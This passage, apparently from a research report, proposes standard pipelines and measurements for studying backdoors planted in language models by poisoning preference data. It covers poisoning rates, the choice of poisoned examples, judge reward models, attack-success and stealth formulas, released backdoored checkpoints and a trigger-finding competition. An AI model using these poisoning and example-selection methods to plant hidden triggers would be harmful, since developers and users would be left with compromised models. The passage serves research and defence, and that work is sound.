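Some faults don't stop a training run, as in a bug report cited by Masters and colleagues in which verl's generation step returned empty answers while training continued. In a poisoning experiment, the model would then appear robust, because a model that trains on empty answers never learns the payload. Users seldom report such problems in public. Pan found only 48 reports of training failures among 7,075 discussion threads from the seven projects. A reference pipeline should count empty and failed answers in every run. It should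 also include one attack known to work, so that researchers can tell a robust model from a broken setup.

### Settings to fix

A common recipe should first specify the base model, down to the exact version of its weights, because *PoisonBench* found success rates from under 1% to over 80% with the same recipe on different models. It should specify the chat template just as exactly, because the template adds the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and a trigger at the end of a prompt sits right beside them.

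Masters and colleagues describe a fault that verl users encountered while training Qwen3-4B with GRPO. The training code inserted an empty thinking section, absent during generation, into the model's turns. The code uses a mask to identify which tokens belong to the model's answers, and over a long conversation the extra sections shifted that mask by tens of tokens. Six users reproduced the fault. Sanderson and colleagues also used Qwen3 models, including the 4B one, so a poisoning study could easily run into the same problem.

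A pipeline's release should list the row numbers of the training, validation and test examples, and of the examples the attacker altered. The best evidence for listing the altered examples comes from SFT, not feedback training. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) planted three backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B, keeping the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed. The attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which examples they poisoned.

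These attacks used between two and nine poisoned examples, so a single weak one could make a large difference. With thousands of flipped pairs, much of that variation should average out, and Rando and Tramèr found that choosing the most harmful conversations was little better than choosing at random. Still, publishing the row numbers takes almost no effort and removes doubt about whether the choice of examples affected the results.

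The same file should include the batch size. Muhamed and colleagues doubled the amount of clean data and kept their chosen poisoned examples. When each training step used the whole dataset, the attack success rate fell to 0%. When each step used a small batch, as is normal practice, it reached 71% in some runs. A group that tested only the whole-dataset version would have concluded that the attack no longer worked.

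Sanderson and colleagues also tested a pipeline with a clean DPO stage between poisoned SFT and PPO with a poisoned reward model. In Llama 3 8B, that stage largely suppressed the SFT backdoor, and the poisoned reward model could not revive it. A backdoor planted during DPO did survive into PPO. Qwen3 8B showed a similar pattern. Results from a pipeline with only SFT and PPO are therefore weak evidence about pipelines that run DPO in between.

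Both PPO studies reused the triggered prompts from the reward model's data during PPO. Neither group tested what happens when a developer writes new prompts for PPO. A reference pipeline should reuse the prompts by default, to match the existing results, and include a second condition with separate prompts.

Sanderson and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0.3. TRL's PPO trainer defaults to 0.05. Pan reports a TRL default of zero, which must refer to TRL's newer methods, such as GRPO. Two groups could therefore both call their settings standard while one applied a penalty six times as strong as the other's.

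The effect of the coefficient $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, so the pipeline has to fix both. Doubling every score from the reward model changes the best policy in the same way as halving $\beta$. The pipeline can fix the scale by supplying the reward model or by rescaling its scores in a stated way. Neither Rando and Tramèr nor Sanderson and colleagues report how the backdoor responds when only $\beta$ changes. Testing this would take much less compute than a full grid of training runs.

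Rando and Tramèr provide the clearest evidence that the length of training matters. Their 3% attack failed after one pass of PPO over the prompts but worked after two, though less well than a 5% attack did after one.

The 5% attack was stronger even though it showed the model fewer triggered prompts, about 2,130 in one pass compared with about 2,550 in two passes at 3%. Rando and Tramèr infer that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts. The reason may be that the reward model poisoned at 3% rewarded harmful answers less consistently. It still ranked 38.2% of triggered pairs correctly, compared with 28.2% at 5%.

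Rando and Tramèr use "epoch" to mean one pass over all the prompts. In TRL's PPO trainer, a "PPO epoch" is instead one pass over a batch of answers. By default, the model trains on each batch four times before generating new answers, and a separate setting determines how many answers it generates in total.

Step counts are also ambiguous. Sanderson and colleagues list one epoch and a batch size of 16 for PPO. With 42,500 prompts, that would take about 2,660 steps, but they plot results at 7,500 steps. Their steps may be smaller than a batch, or the model may have seen the prompts more than once. Reporting the total number of prompts and sampled answers would remove the ambiguity.

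Nobody has isolated how the choice between LoRA and full training affects feedback poisoning. Sanderson and colleagues used LoRA for PPO but full training for DPO, with a learning rate 16 times as high for PPO. They followed published advice on making LoRA match full training, but that advice concerns ordinary performance, and a rare behaviour such as a backdoor might respond differently. Using LoRA for both methods would at least remove this difference from the comparison.

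Masters and colleagues cite an OpenRLHF bug report in which the reward curves of two runs with the same random seed diverged because one used vLLM 0.8.1 and the other 0.8.3. The pipeline should therefore come as a container, a sealed copy of all the software, with the versions of the framework, generation engine and numerical libraries locked.

### A frozen recipe and a current one

If the maintainers froze all these choices for years, researchers could compare a result from 2029 with one from 2026. But the Anthropic pairs date from 2022 and LLaMA-2 from 2023, and few developers would now build an assistant from either. Training practice has also changed in ways that matter for the attack. Pan read 13 technical reports on large open-weight models, and four of them describe training without a KL term. Researchers using a frozen recipe for PPO with a KL penalty could keep getting consistent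 results about a procedure that many developers have abandoned.

A current recipe would resemble practice more closely but would keep changing. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* describes post-training as a field that "keeps invalidating its own assumptions". In the history of the seven frameworks, Pan counted 426 occasions on which developers added or removed an algorithm option or changed a default. Some changes affect users who only update the software. In NVIDIA's framework, NeMo-RL, a bug fix in 2026 changed the gradient of the KL penalty in every run that uses one. A group that repeated an old poisoning experiment after such an update might get a weaker backdoor and wrongly conclude that the original attack was fragile.

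A pair of recipes would be a reasonable compromise. One would never change, and the other would appear in dated editions, perhaps once a year. A possible version for late 2026 might look like this:

| Setting | Frozen recipe | Current recipe, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Llama 3 8B; Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Recent open models of similar sizes |
| Stages | SFT, then either DPO or a reward model and PPO | SFT, DPO, then GRPO with automatic checks |
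| Preference data | Anthropic harmlessness pairs | Preference pairs from the OLMo 3 release |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | Same as for the reward model, plus a condition with separate prompts | Published list, separate from the DPO prompts |
| KL penalty | 0.3, plus a condition with a lower value | None, as in OLMo 3 |
| Length of training | One pass, plus a condition with two | As in the published recipe |
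| Weights trained | LoRA in DPO and PPO | As in the published recipe |
| Software | One container, never updated | One container for each edition |

Each new edition would need bridging runs, in which the maintainers repeat a few attacks and clean controls under both the old and new editions. Without them, nobody could tell whether a backdoor had weakened because models had improved or because the recipe had changed.

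The maintainers could sensibly require that at least three of the seven frameworks support a method before it enters the current recipe. They would then not have to follow every new paper. Of the 1,598 general training methods that Pan found in papers from January 2025 to June 2026, 37 were supported by at least one of the frameworks and only 7 by three or more.

Most studies could use just one of the two recipes, so having both need not double the work. Studies that compare attacks or defences need the frozen recipe, while those that make claims about the risk to today's developers need the current one.

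### What a grid of runs would cost

Sanderson and colleagues used one H100 GPU for each SFT run, two for each DPO run and two for each PPO run with LoRA. They do not report how long the runs took, so the cost has to come from an estimate. For SFT, DPO and reward models, a standard approximation is

$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{c\,N\,T}{3600\,F},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of tokens and $F$ is the number of operations the GPU performs per second. The factor $c$ is the number of operations per parameter and token. It is about 8 for training with a common memory-saving method, and about 10 for DPO, where the reference model also has to read each answer. A well-used H100 manages roughly $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second.

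With the published settings, SFT on 24,500 examples uses 25 million tokens if every example has the maximum length of 1,024 tokens. On the same assumption, the 42,500 preference pairs, with two answers each and a limit of 512 tokens, give 44 million. Most real examples are shorter, so these figures are overestimates.

PPO's compute has to be estimated differently because the model spends much of its time generating answers. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a 7B model training on school mathematics problems processed 730 tokens per second per GPU with TRL and 1,500 with verl. One pass over 42,500 prompts, with up to 512 tokens for each prompt and its answer, is at most 22 million tokens, which would take 8.3 GPU-hours at TRL's speed. Doubling this to allow for PPO's reward and value models gives 16.6 GPU-hours.

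A grid of the four models that Sanderson and colleagues used, five poisoning rates (0%, 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%) and three random seeds has 60 combinations. The attacker poisons only the preference pairs, so all five rates can share the same SFT model. For this estimate, compute rises in proportion to model size, and the GPUs in the speed test count as H100s.

| Stage | Runs in the grid | GPU-hours for one 8B run | GPU-hours for the grid |
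|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12 | 1.1 | 9 |
| DPO | 60 | 2.4 | 98 |
| Reward model | 60 | 1.9 | 77 |
| PPO | 60 | 16.6 | 675 |
| Total | 192 | | about 860 |

PPO accounts for almost four fifths of the total, so a group that studied only DPO could run its part of the grid in about 107 GPU-hours. The choice of framework matters nearly as much, since the total would fall to about 510 GPU-hours with verl's speed instead of TRL's. OpenRLHF's developers claim an even larger advantage over TRL. Masters and colleagues quote figures in which one pass of GRPO over a set of mathematics problems took 1,657 seconds with OpenRLHF and 5,189 with an optimised version of TRL on the same hardware.

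The estimate leaves out evaluation, tuning and failed runs. Since PPO usually needs some tuning, a careful group might set aside twice the total, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. A second pass of PPO in every run would add another 675.

Published run times would make such guesswork unnecessary, but the frameworks' built-in timers are a poor source for them. According to Masters and colleagues, TRL's time for a training step covers only the weight update, while verl's also includes generating the answers, and the two can differ by a factor of five. The job's total running time multiplied by the number of GPUs is a safer measure.

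### The attacker's budget

Researchers use all 860 GPU-hours to measure the effect of the flipped labels. An annotator who flips 2,000 labels needs no GPU. When Sanderson and colleagues refer to a budget, they mean the share of the data that the attacker alters.

The two budgets overlap when an attacker trains models to decide which examples to poison. In small-scale tests, Muhamed and colleagues used 1,500 training runs to choose two to five examples for each backdoor. The average attack success rate was 77%, compared with 24% for examples chosen at random. Both attacks altered the same number of examples, so a table listing only the poisoning rate would show no difference between them.

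An attacker can also do much of this search with little compute. Muhamed and colleagues trained a scoring model on short runs and used it to pick examples for longer ones, where they needed only about ten full-scale trials. For a backdoor that makes the model refuse ordinary requests, success rose from 20% with random examples to 80% with the selected ones.

With a 360-million-parameter model, each trial took about a minute, and about 370 trials, or roughly six hours of computing, were enough to reach 68%. All these results are for SFT. The same search would take far more computing with PPO, where a single trial on an 8B model may take most of a day on one GPU. A fair comparison should report how many examples the attacker altered, how many training runs they needed, and how much computing the researchers used to measure the result.

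### Small models and compute tiers

Training only the smallest model would cut the grid from 860 GPU-hours to about 67, but the results would be misleading about PPO. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack on SFT and the reward model even with 10% of the pairs flipped, while the larger models acquired the backdoor at 5%. A group that could train only the small model might have concluded that PPO protects against feedback poisoning in general.

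The same small model was easy to poison through DPO, so it could learn the behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues attribute the PPO result to a threshold in model capacity. The training settings are another possible explanation, because they list a single set for all four models, and a penalty or learning rate that suits an 8B model may work poorly for a 1.7B model. Varying those settings on the small model would test this with little compute.

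*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested many clean training methods under the same conditions and found that their ranking also depends on model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points, but that lead can't be assumed to hold in larger models.

Poisoned examples also don't always transfer between models. Muhamed and colleagues tested examples chosen for LLaMA-3-8B on nine other models. For two of the three backdoors, these examples beat the best of ten random choices on six of the nine models, and for the third they did so on only four.

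Small models are still useful for finding bugs and for ruling out attacks that fail even through DPO. A reference pipeline could therefore define three tiers, with costs based on the same assumptions as the grid:

| Tier | Runs | H100-hours | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Qwen3 1.7B; two poisoning rates; one seed; DPO and PPO | 9 | Checking that the code works |
| Standard | One 8B model; three rates; three seeds; DPO and PPO | 190 | Claims about an attack or defence on that model |
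| Full | Four models; five rates; three seeds; DPO and PPO | 860 | Claims about model size and poisoning rate |

A successful attack in the trial tier is worth reporting, but a failed PPO attack there should count only as a reason to try a larger model. The difference that was not visible with the 1.7B model would have appeared in the standard tier. Standard-tier experiments would not show whether a result holds for another model family, so groups that choose different 8B models could pool their results.

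Many students cannot afford even the standard tier, but a 2024 competition to find the triggers in poisoned models suggests that small grants can help. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes grants of 500 Swiss francs, enough for about 100 hours on one A100, an older GPU than the H100. The organisers funded all five teams that applied, most of them bachelor's students. Two of the three winning teams, according to the organisers, could not have taken part without the grants.

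Those teams only had to search models the organisers had already trained. An H100 does this kind of work perhaps two to three times as fast as an A100. A grant of the same size would therefore cover the trial tier several times over, but the standard tier would need four to six.

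## Fixed reward models and common measurements

Two groups could run identical training and still report different results if they measure the harmfulness of the finished model's answers differently. Many studies use a reward model for this measurement. The training may also have used another reward model, so a reference pipeline has to specify both.

### Training and judging

The training reward model supplies the scores that PPO or GRPO maximises, and in a poisoning study it may be the attacker's main target. The judge reward model scores the finished model's answers and has no effect on training. Rando and Tramèr used a separate 7B reward model, trained on the original labels, as the judge. A poisoned judge could have made a successful attack look like an improvement, because it would score harmful answers higher when the trigger is present.

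Even an unpoisoned reward model is a poor judge of a model trained against it. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Llama and Qwen models against Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. Two other judges scored the answers but did not affect the reward. According to the main outside judge, harmful answers that Jev confidently rated safe became rarer in all 11 runs, though the drop was statistically clear in only seven. In most runs, however, they made up a growing share of the remaining harmful answers. Jev's own scores overstated the improvement.

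When studies use the same judge, their final scores can be compared, whichever attack or algorithm they use. Using the same reward model for training isolates the policy stage, in which the language model learns from that reward model's scores. If two groups train against the same poisoned reward model and only one group's model ends up with a backdoor, the difference must come from the starting model, the prompts or the settings of that stage.

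The choice of training reward model can noticeably change a policy's safety score. *CleanRM* (2026) compared ways of fitting a reward model to noisy preference data, then trained Qwen3-8B against each resulting model with GRPO. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the safety score was 0.665 with ordinary fitting and 0.727 with one of the noise-correcting methods. That gap is as large as some differences between attacks in the poisoning literature.

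A fixed training reward model also rules out many experiments, such as testing a new way of choosing which labels to flip or a filter that removes suspicious pairs before reward modelling. A standard therefore needs a matched set, with one clean reward model and several poisoned ones that differ only in the altered pairs. Groups that study reward-model training would still train their own models and report accuracy on the same ordinary and triggered test pairs. The full grid of training runs already includes 60 reward models, so the matched set needs no extra training.

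A reference pipeline needs a separate, matched set of reward models for each base model. A single set for all base models would be simpler but would probably work badly. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran PPO on one SFT model from the Tulu 3 project with 17 different reward models. Reward models built from a different starting point than the SFT model often failed to improve it, even when they scored well on the benchmark. This happened even with reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same pretrained model as the Tulu model. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model rather than reuse its weights.

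### Formulas for success and stealth

Fu and colleagues define two measures for each attack in their benchmark. For the attack that makes a model mention a brand or political term, they are

$$\mathrm{AS} = f^{\text{trigger}} - f^{\text{clean}}, \qquad \mathrm{SS} = 1 - \lvert f^{\text{no-trigger}} - f^{\text{clean}} \rvert.$$

AS is attack success and SS is the stealth score. The poisoned model mentions the term in a share $f^{\text{trigger}}$ of its answers when the trigger is present and $f^{\text{no-trigger}}$ when it is absent. The share for a clean model, trained with the same settings on unaltered data, is $f^{\text{clean}}$.

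The second attack lowers the quality of triggered answers, so the formulas use a judge's average score $r$ instead:

$$\mathrm{AS} = r^{\text{clean}} - r^{\text{trigger}}, \qquad \mathrm{SS} = 1 - \lvert r^{\text{no-trigger}} - r^{\text{clean}} \rvert.$$

The judge is ArmoRM, an open reward model that scores qualities such as helpfulness and honesty separately. Fu and colleagues multiply all these results by 100.

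Subtracting the clean model's result is a strength because it keeps ordinary behaviour from counting as part of the attack. But the stealth score is misleadingly high when the payload is rare. The clean Llama-2-7B mentioned Tesla in 5 of 8,552 test answers. The poisoned version's stealth score of 97.17 implies about 247 such answers without the trigger, almost fifty times as many. With the trigger, it mentioned Tesla in about 369 answers. Most of the increase therefore appeared even without the trigger, so the attack hardly counts as a backdoor.

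The formulas also have only one value for the clean model. A trigger can change an unpoisoned model's answers through its wording alone, as Guo and colleagues found with their long block of instructions. Testing both models with and without the trigger would separate the two effects:

$$\text{net effect} = \big(f_{\text{poisoned}}^{\text{trigger}} - f_{\text{poisoned}}^{\text{no-trigger}}\big) - \big(f_{\text{clean}}^{\text{trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}^{\text{no-trigger}}\big)$$

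Studies should print all four rates as well, because a single difference can hide a model that misbehaves all the time.

### Why judges' scores share no unit

The usual loss for a reward model depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to prompt $x$ leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of zero therefore has no fixed meaning, and two equally accurate reward models can give the same answers very different average scores.

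The meaning of a one-point gap also varies, because noisy labels tend to shrink the gaps between scores and longer training can widen them. Large gaps also can't be reliably read as probabilities. In the 2024 trigger-finding competition, one planted trigger lowered the average score by 14.76 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of that size corresponds to odds of about 2.6 million to one, which are too extreme to estimate from the 42,000 training pairs.

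This limits what readers can conclude from some published scores. Sanderson and colleagues scored each model with a clean reward model built from the same base model. In one of their DPO experiments, Llama 3 8B's answers averaged 1.14 without a trigger and −5.23 with one. The direction of that change is informative, but a six-point drop on a Qwen model could mean something different because a different reward model produced the scores. A group also can't apply the stealth formula to scores from just any reward model. With scores like those in the competition, a shift of three points would give a stealth score of −2 before multiplying by 100.

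Even with a shared judge, drops in score are hard to compare across models, because a model with a higher clean score can lose more points. In the attack on helpfulness, OLMo-1B lost 31 points from a clean score of 41, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 58 from a clean score of 64. The larger model lost nearly twice as many points, but if the lowest possible score is about zero, the proportional losses were closer, at 74% and 90%.

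Rando and Tramèr deleted the trigger before scoring so that only the answers could affect the difference in scores. This follows from the same mathematics. When a judge scores two answers to one prompt, $c(x)$ cancels in the difference. If the trigger stays in one of the prompts, the prompts differ and the constants need not cancel. A clean judge has also not been trained on the trigger, so the trigger's effect on the score is unpredictable. If the trigger lowered every score by three points, an unpoisoned model would appear to have a backdoor.

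Deleting the trigger works when it is a fixed word or phrase, but not when it is the topic of the prompt. In the BenchDoor experiment, for example, any question about AI activated the payload. Researchers then have to compare the poisoned and clean models' answers to the same prompts.

### Rescaling the competition scores

Rando and colleagues ranked the teams by adding up the judge's average scores for five poisoned models, where a lower score meant more harmful answers. The sum gives most weight to the models whose scores can fall furthest. Dividing each drop by the drop that the planted trigger causes puts the five on a common scale:

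$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{s_{\text{no trigger}} - s_{\text{submitted}}}{s_{\text{no trigger}} - s_{\text{planted}}}$$

Here $s$ is the average score on the private test prompts. On model 1, the winning team's share was $(2.742 + 6.976)/(2.742 + 12.018)$, or about 66%.

| Model | No trigger | Planted trigger | Winning team's trigger | Possible drop | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
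| 1 | 2.742 | −12.018 | −6.976 | 14.760 | 66% |
| 2 | 2.504 | −7.135 | −6.972 | 9.639 | 98% |
| 3 | 1.857 | −5.875 | −5.648 | 7.732 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.180 | −5.184 | −7.089 | 8.364 | 123% |
| 5 | 1.766 | −7.521 | −6.729 | 9.287 | 91% |

The possible drops add up to 49.782 points. Model 1 accounts for 14.760 of them, about 30%, though it is one of five models. Recovering an extra tenth of the backdoor on model 1 was worth almost twice as many points as on model 3. If the five models are weighted equally, the winning team recovered 95% of the possible drop on average, compared with 91% of the summed drop. The top five teams stay in the same order, but fourth and fifth are nearly tied, at about 63.9% and 63.8%.

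Multiplying every score by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the recovered share, so the share doesn't depend on the scores' arbitrary unit. It can still mislead if the reward model ranks answers wrongly. The 123% share recovered on model 4 shows that the planted trigger is not an upper limit, as the organisers had warned, but it may also reflect the reward model's errors. Teams had the same reward model that later ranked them, and the winners' search kept changes that lowered the score it gave. A second judge hidden from the teams could show whether the answers really became more harmful.

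Random strings can score above zero on this measure, so zero is not quite the right baseline. The organisers also tried five random strings on each model, using a separate set of prompts. By the same formula, these recovered between 2% (model 2) and 30% (model 4), so a team that submitted a random string could appear to have found part of a backdoor. The measure also becomes unstable when the planted backdoor is weak. If the planted trigger lowered the score by only half a point, a random string that lowered it by three points would "recover" 600%. A standard should therefore include the random-string result and set a minimum drop for the planted trigger.

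### Testing the judge

The clean 7B reward model that Rando and Tramèr used matched the human labels on 73.1% of ordinary test pairs from its own dataset. Annotators often disagreed about which answer was less harmful, and some labels are probably wrong, so the model may be more accurate than this figure suggests. Averaging over many prompts also cancels much of the random error, but not the systematic errors, which matter more.

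One of these involves answers with almost no content. When Rando and Tramèr gave their PPO-trained models harmful prompts without the trigger, some replied "Sorry, what?" or with three dots. A judge of harmlessness has little reason to mark such replies down, so a model could look safe on these prompts because it has stopped working as an assistant. *RSI Arena* (2026) found a similar effect when it compared a base model with versions that AI agents had trained further. The base model did well on two safety tests because it seldom answered coherently.

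The opposite problem is a model that repeats one harmful sentence whatever the question. The competition's rules banned triggers that had this effect. A pipeline should count empty, repeated and incoherent answers separately. It should also test whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as the 250 in XSTest.

A judge built from the same base model as the tested model may share its biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from different base models on identical preference data with identical settings. Those built on Llama favoured words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and friendship. Two judges trained on the same data can therefore still score answers differently. The tests used one-word answers to questions about values,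 so they don't prove that the same happens with harmful answers. Rando and Tramèr's judge and tested models were all LLaMA-2 models, so a second judge from another family would be a useful check.

Shared data can cause a similar problem. Fu and colleagues trained models on pairs selected using UltraFeedback's ratings, then scored the models' answers with the parts of ArmoRM that predict those ratings. This is a sensible test of whether the attack reversed the ratings, but it is weaker evidence that people would find the answers less honest or helpful, because ArmoRM may reproduce any biases in the ratings.

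Adding more automatic judges helps less than one might expect because their errors overlap. Lee and colleagues found that Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful. Another safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, missed 15 of the same 30, whereas about 3 would be expected if the errors were independent. In a separate check on answers from late in training, large language models acting as judges caught at most 1 of 10 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. Agreement between automatic judges therefore cannot replace human checks. Lee and colleagues had two annotators label 200 answers, which is manageable for most studies.

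Public benchmarks can at least rule out bad reward models. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, 450 of them about safety. Each safety prompt has one answer that declines and three that comply, and the reward model must score the refusal highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In Malik and colleagues' published results, the best reward model scored 84.1% overall and 96.7% on safety. These scores are not directly comparable with the 73.1% on the Anthropic pairs, where guessing gives 50% and the labels are noisier. The safety test also doesn't involve ranking harmful answers by severity, so a reward model could do well by favouring anything that resembles a refusal. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses eight public test suites, including RM-Bench, JudgeBench and PKU-SafeRLHF, so maintainers can check a candidate on several.

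These scores are a weaker guide to which reward model to train against. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly (0.87) with how well a reward model picks the best of several answers, but are only a rough guide to how well it works for PPO. One explanation, from *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), is that ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally, although some are harmless or even useful in training. The paper's adjusted measures usually predict training results better, but the correlation can still be weak.

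A frozen recipe should use a judge with open weights that maintainers can store. Commercial judges change, although checking a new version can be cheap. Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 test answers with an updated version of Jev for $0.14, and the two versions agreed on at least 98% of the answers in each dataset. A group that keeps the tested models' answers could rescore old experiments in the same way.

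### Success rates and severity

An attack success rate avoids the arbitrary scale of reward scores, since it only counts answers that meet a definition of success. But success rates can also be hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a success rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on what counts as success, which prompts the test draws from, and what the attacker may do. Two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each study measures its own accurately. The paper's examples are jailbreaks, but the argument applies equally to backdoors.

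The number of attempts affects the measured rate of harmful answers, which is easy to overlook. If a triggered prompt produces a harmful answer 10% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 20 independent attempts is 88%. A study that reports the most harmful of 20 answers therefore isn't directly comparable with one that reports a single answer. Sampling settings also matter. Rando and Tramèr always took the most likely next token, while Fu and colleagues sampled with some randomness.

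Sanderson and colleagues inspected answers by hand and counted nonsensical replies as failed attacks. They counted an answer that only offers to help as a success, the same as one with detailed instructions. They recognised this limitation and also reported clean reward-model scores. In some experiments, more SFT poison made triggered answers more harmful even though the success rate barely changed.

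Average scores also hide information, because they don't show how many answers got worse. A mean drop of five points could come from every answer losing about five points or from half of them losing ten. Studies should therefore report both the success rate and the distribution of per-prompt score differences.

A grader's error rate can also differ between models. Suppose two models each comply with 60% of triggered requests, but one answers bluntly and the other adds warnings. A grader that recognises 95% of the blunt harmful answers and 75% of the harmful answers with warnings would report compliance rates of 57% and 45%. Testing more prompts would not remove this false difference and would make it look more certain.

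### Sampling error and training seeds

For a success rate $p$ on $n$ independent prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Sanderson and colleagues used 250 prompts for most tests, which gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points when the success rate is 50%. The margin for the difference between two such models is nearly 9 points if the samples are independent. Zero successes in 250 prompts would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.2%.

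Smaller samples make it harder to tell a real effect from chance. Fu and colleagues checked their attack for side effects by having GPT-4o-mini compare answers to 100 prompts. After one poisoning attack, Phi-2's win rate for helpfulness rose from 63% to 75%, which they describe as an improvement. The margin of error on that difference is about 13 points, so it could easily be chance. Sampling several answers per prompt adds less information than it seems to, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. Lee and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts.

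These margins describe how the rate might change if researchers tested the same checkpoint on other prompts. They don't include variation between training runs, and training again with a different random seed produces a different checkpoint. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, the seed determines the adapter's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Either could affect whether a model learns a rare behaviour.

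If three runs have success rates of 40%, 55% and 70% on 250 prompts each, each rate has a margin of error of about 6 points. But the 95% interval for the average of all possible runs, calculated from these three results, extends from roughly 18% to 92%. Training more models would narrow this interval, while testing 10,000 prompts per run would barely change it. Lee and colleagues saw runs differ in this way when they trained Llama against another safety classifier, WildGuard, with two seeds per condition. According to one outside judge, the harm that WildGuard missed rose significantly in one run but not in the other.

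A fair comparison should vary the training seed while keeping the poisoned examples fixed, then vary the examples separately. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether an unstable result comes from training or from the attacker's choice of data.

### A minimum reporting set

Every poisoned model needs a clean counterpart that uses the same base model, examples, training order, settings and seed, but has the original answers and labels.

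| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Training reward model | Exact weights; poisoning rate; accuracy on ordinary and triggered pairs |
| Judge | Exact version; base model and training data; benchmark results; agreement with people on about 200 answers |
| Test conditions | Poisoned and clean models, each with and without the trigger; a random string as a control |
| Success rate | Definition of success; grader; counts for every condition |
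| Severity | Score differences prompt by prompt, with the trigger removed before scoring |
| Usefulness | Share of empty, repeated and incoherent answers; refusals of harmless requests |
| Sampling | Test prompts; sampling settings; number of answers per prompt |
| Uncertainty | Margin of error across prompts; separate results for at least three training seeds |

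## The public checkpoints poisoned through feedback

Common measurements are most useful when different groups can apply them to the same models. SPY Lab, which studies the security and privacy of machine learning at ETH Zurich, appears to be the only group that has published working backdoored models it made by corrupting preference pairs. It released one set of models with Rando and Tramèr's 2023 paper and another for a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

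### The 2023 release

Rando and Tramèr released their code and the reward models and chat models they call the most important, but did not list these models. The weights are on Hugging Face, where users must log in, share their contact details and accept conditions before downloading them.

One of the chat models has a poisoning rate of 4%, just below the 5% at which a general backdoor first appeared in the experiments. The reward model with the same poisoning rate had already learned the attack, since it ranked only 30.4% of triggered pairs correctly. The chat model is therefore useful for studying how a backdoor gets lost during PPO, and could help test whether a detector reacts to poisoned training that left no general backdoor. Few people seem to have tried this, since the model's page showed no downloads in the previous month. The page for SPY Lab's reward model with a 10% poisoning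 rate also showed none.

### The competition at SaTML 2024

Rando and colleagues challenged participants to find the triggers hidden in five chat models. The organisers trained each model from LLaMA-2 7B on the Anthropic harmlessness pairs, using the RLHF method from the 2023 paper. To make every backdoor strong, they poisoned 25% of the pairs (about 10,500 of 42,000), five times the rate at which the attack first worked in the earlier experiments.

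Each of the five models has its own trigger. The triggers vary in length, and some consist of English words run together, while one is mostly digits and punctuation. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that none of the triggers contained a space and that some were readable in English.

Participants received the training pairs, 500 validation pairs, starter code and a clean 7B reward model. For each chat model, they had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens (words or word fragments) that made the model's answers as harmful as possible when added to the end of every question. The string could not contain instructions of its own, and participants could not use other datasets. The organisers added each string to 2,300 private test questions, averaged the reward model's scores for each chat model and summed the five averages. Participants could not try every string, because with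 about 32,000 possible tokens for each position, there are roughly $3\times10^{22}$ strings of five tokens alone.

Twelve teams made valid submissions. The total score was 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. A team called TML won with −33.4, ahead of Krystof Mitka with −29.7 and a team called Cod with −20.4. Four other teams had totals below zero. The last-placed team scored 12.7, slightly worse than the score with no trigger.

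| Model | Planted trigger | TML | Krystof Mitka | Cod | Best of the other nine teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.018 | −6.976 | −5.768 | −6.087 | −6.040 |
| 2 | −7.135 | −6.972 | −6.480 | −5.053 | −5.831 |
| 3 | −5.875 | −5.648 | −4.936 | −4.754 | −4.604 |
| 4 | −5.184 | −7.089 | −5.184 | −4.859 | −6.019 |
| 5 | −7.521 | −6.729 | −7.326 | 0.304 | −1.230 |

Mitka found the exact trigger for model 4 and all but the last character of the trigger for model 5. TML beat the planted trigger on model 4 with a string that shares no token with it. Rando and colleagues describe this as the only submission to beat a planted trigger, but their leaderboard contains a second, from the fifth-placed team on the same model. A team could therefore do well by recovering the trigger or by finding an unrelated string with a similar effect, and the score does not show which it did.

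### The embedding shortcut

The top two entries both relied on comparing the five models. A language model stores each token as an embedding, which in these models is a list of 4,096 numbers. Training mainly changes the embeddings of tokens that appear in the training text, and a quarter of the prompts contained the trigger. Because all five models were trained from the same base model on nearly the same data, most tokens had similar embeddings in all of them. The tokens in a trigger stood out because only one of the five models had been trained on them so often.

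For each pair of models $r$ and $s$, TML measured how far apart the two embeddings of token $i$ were:

$$d_i^{rs} = \lVert v_i^r - v_i^s \rVert_2$$

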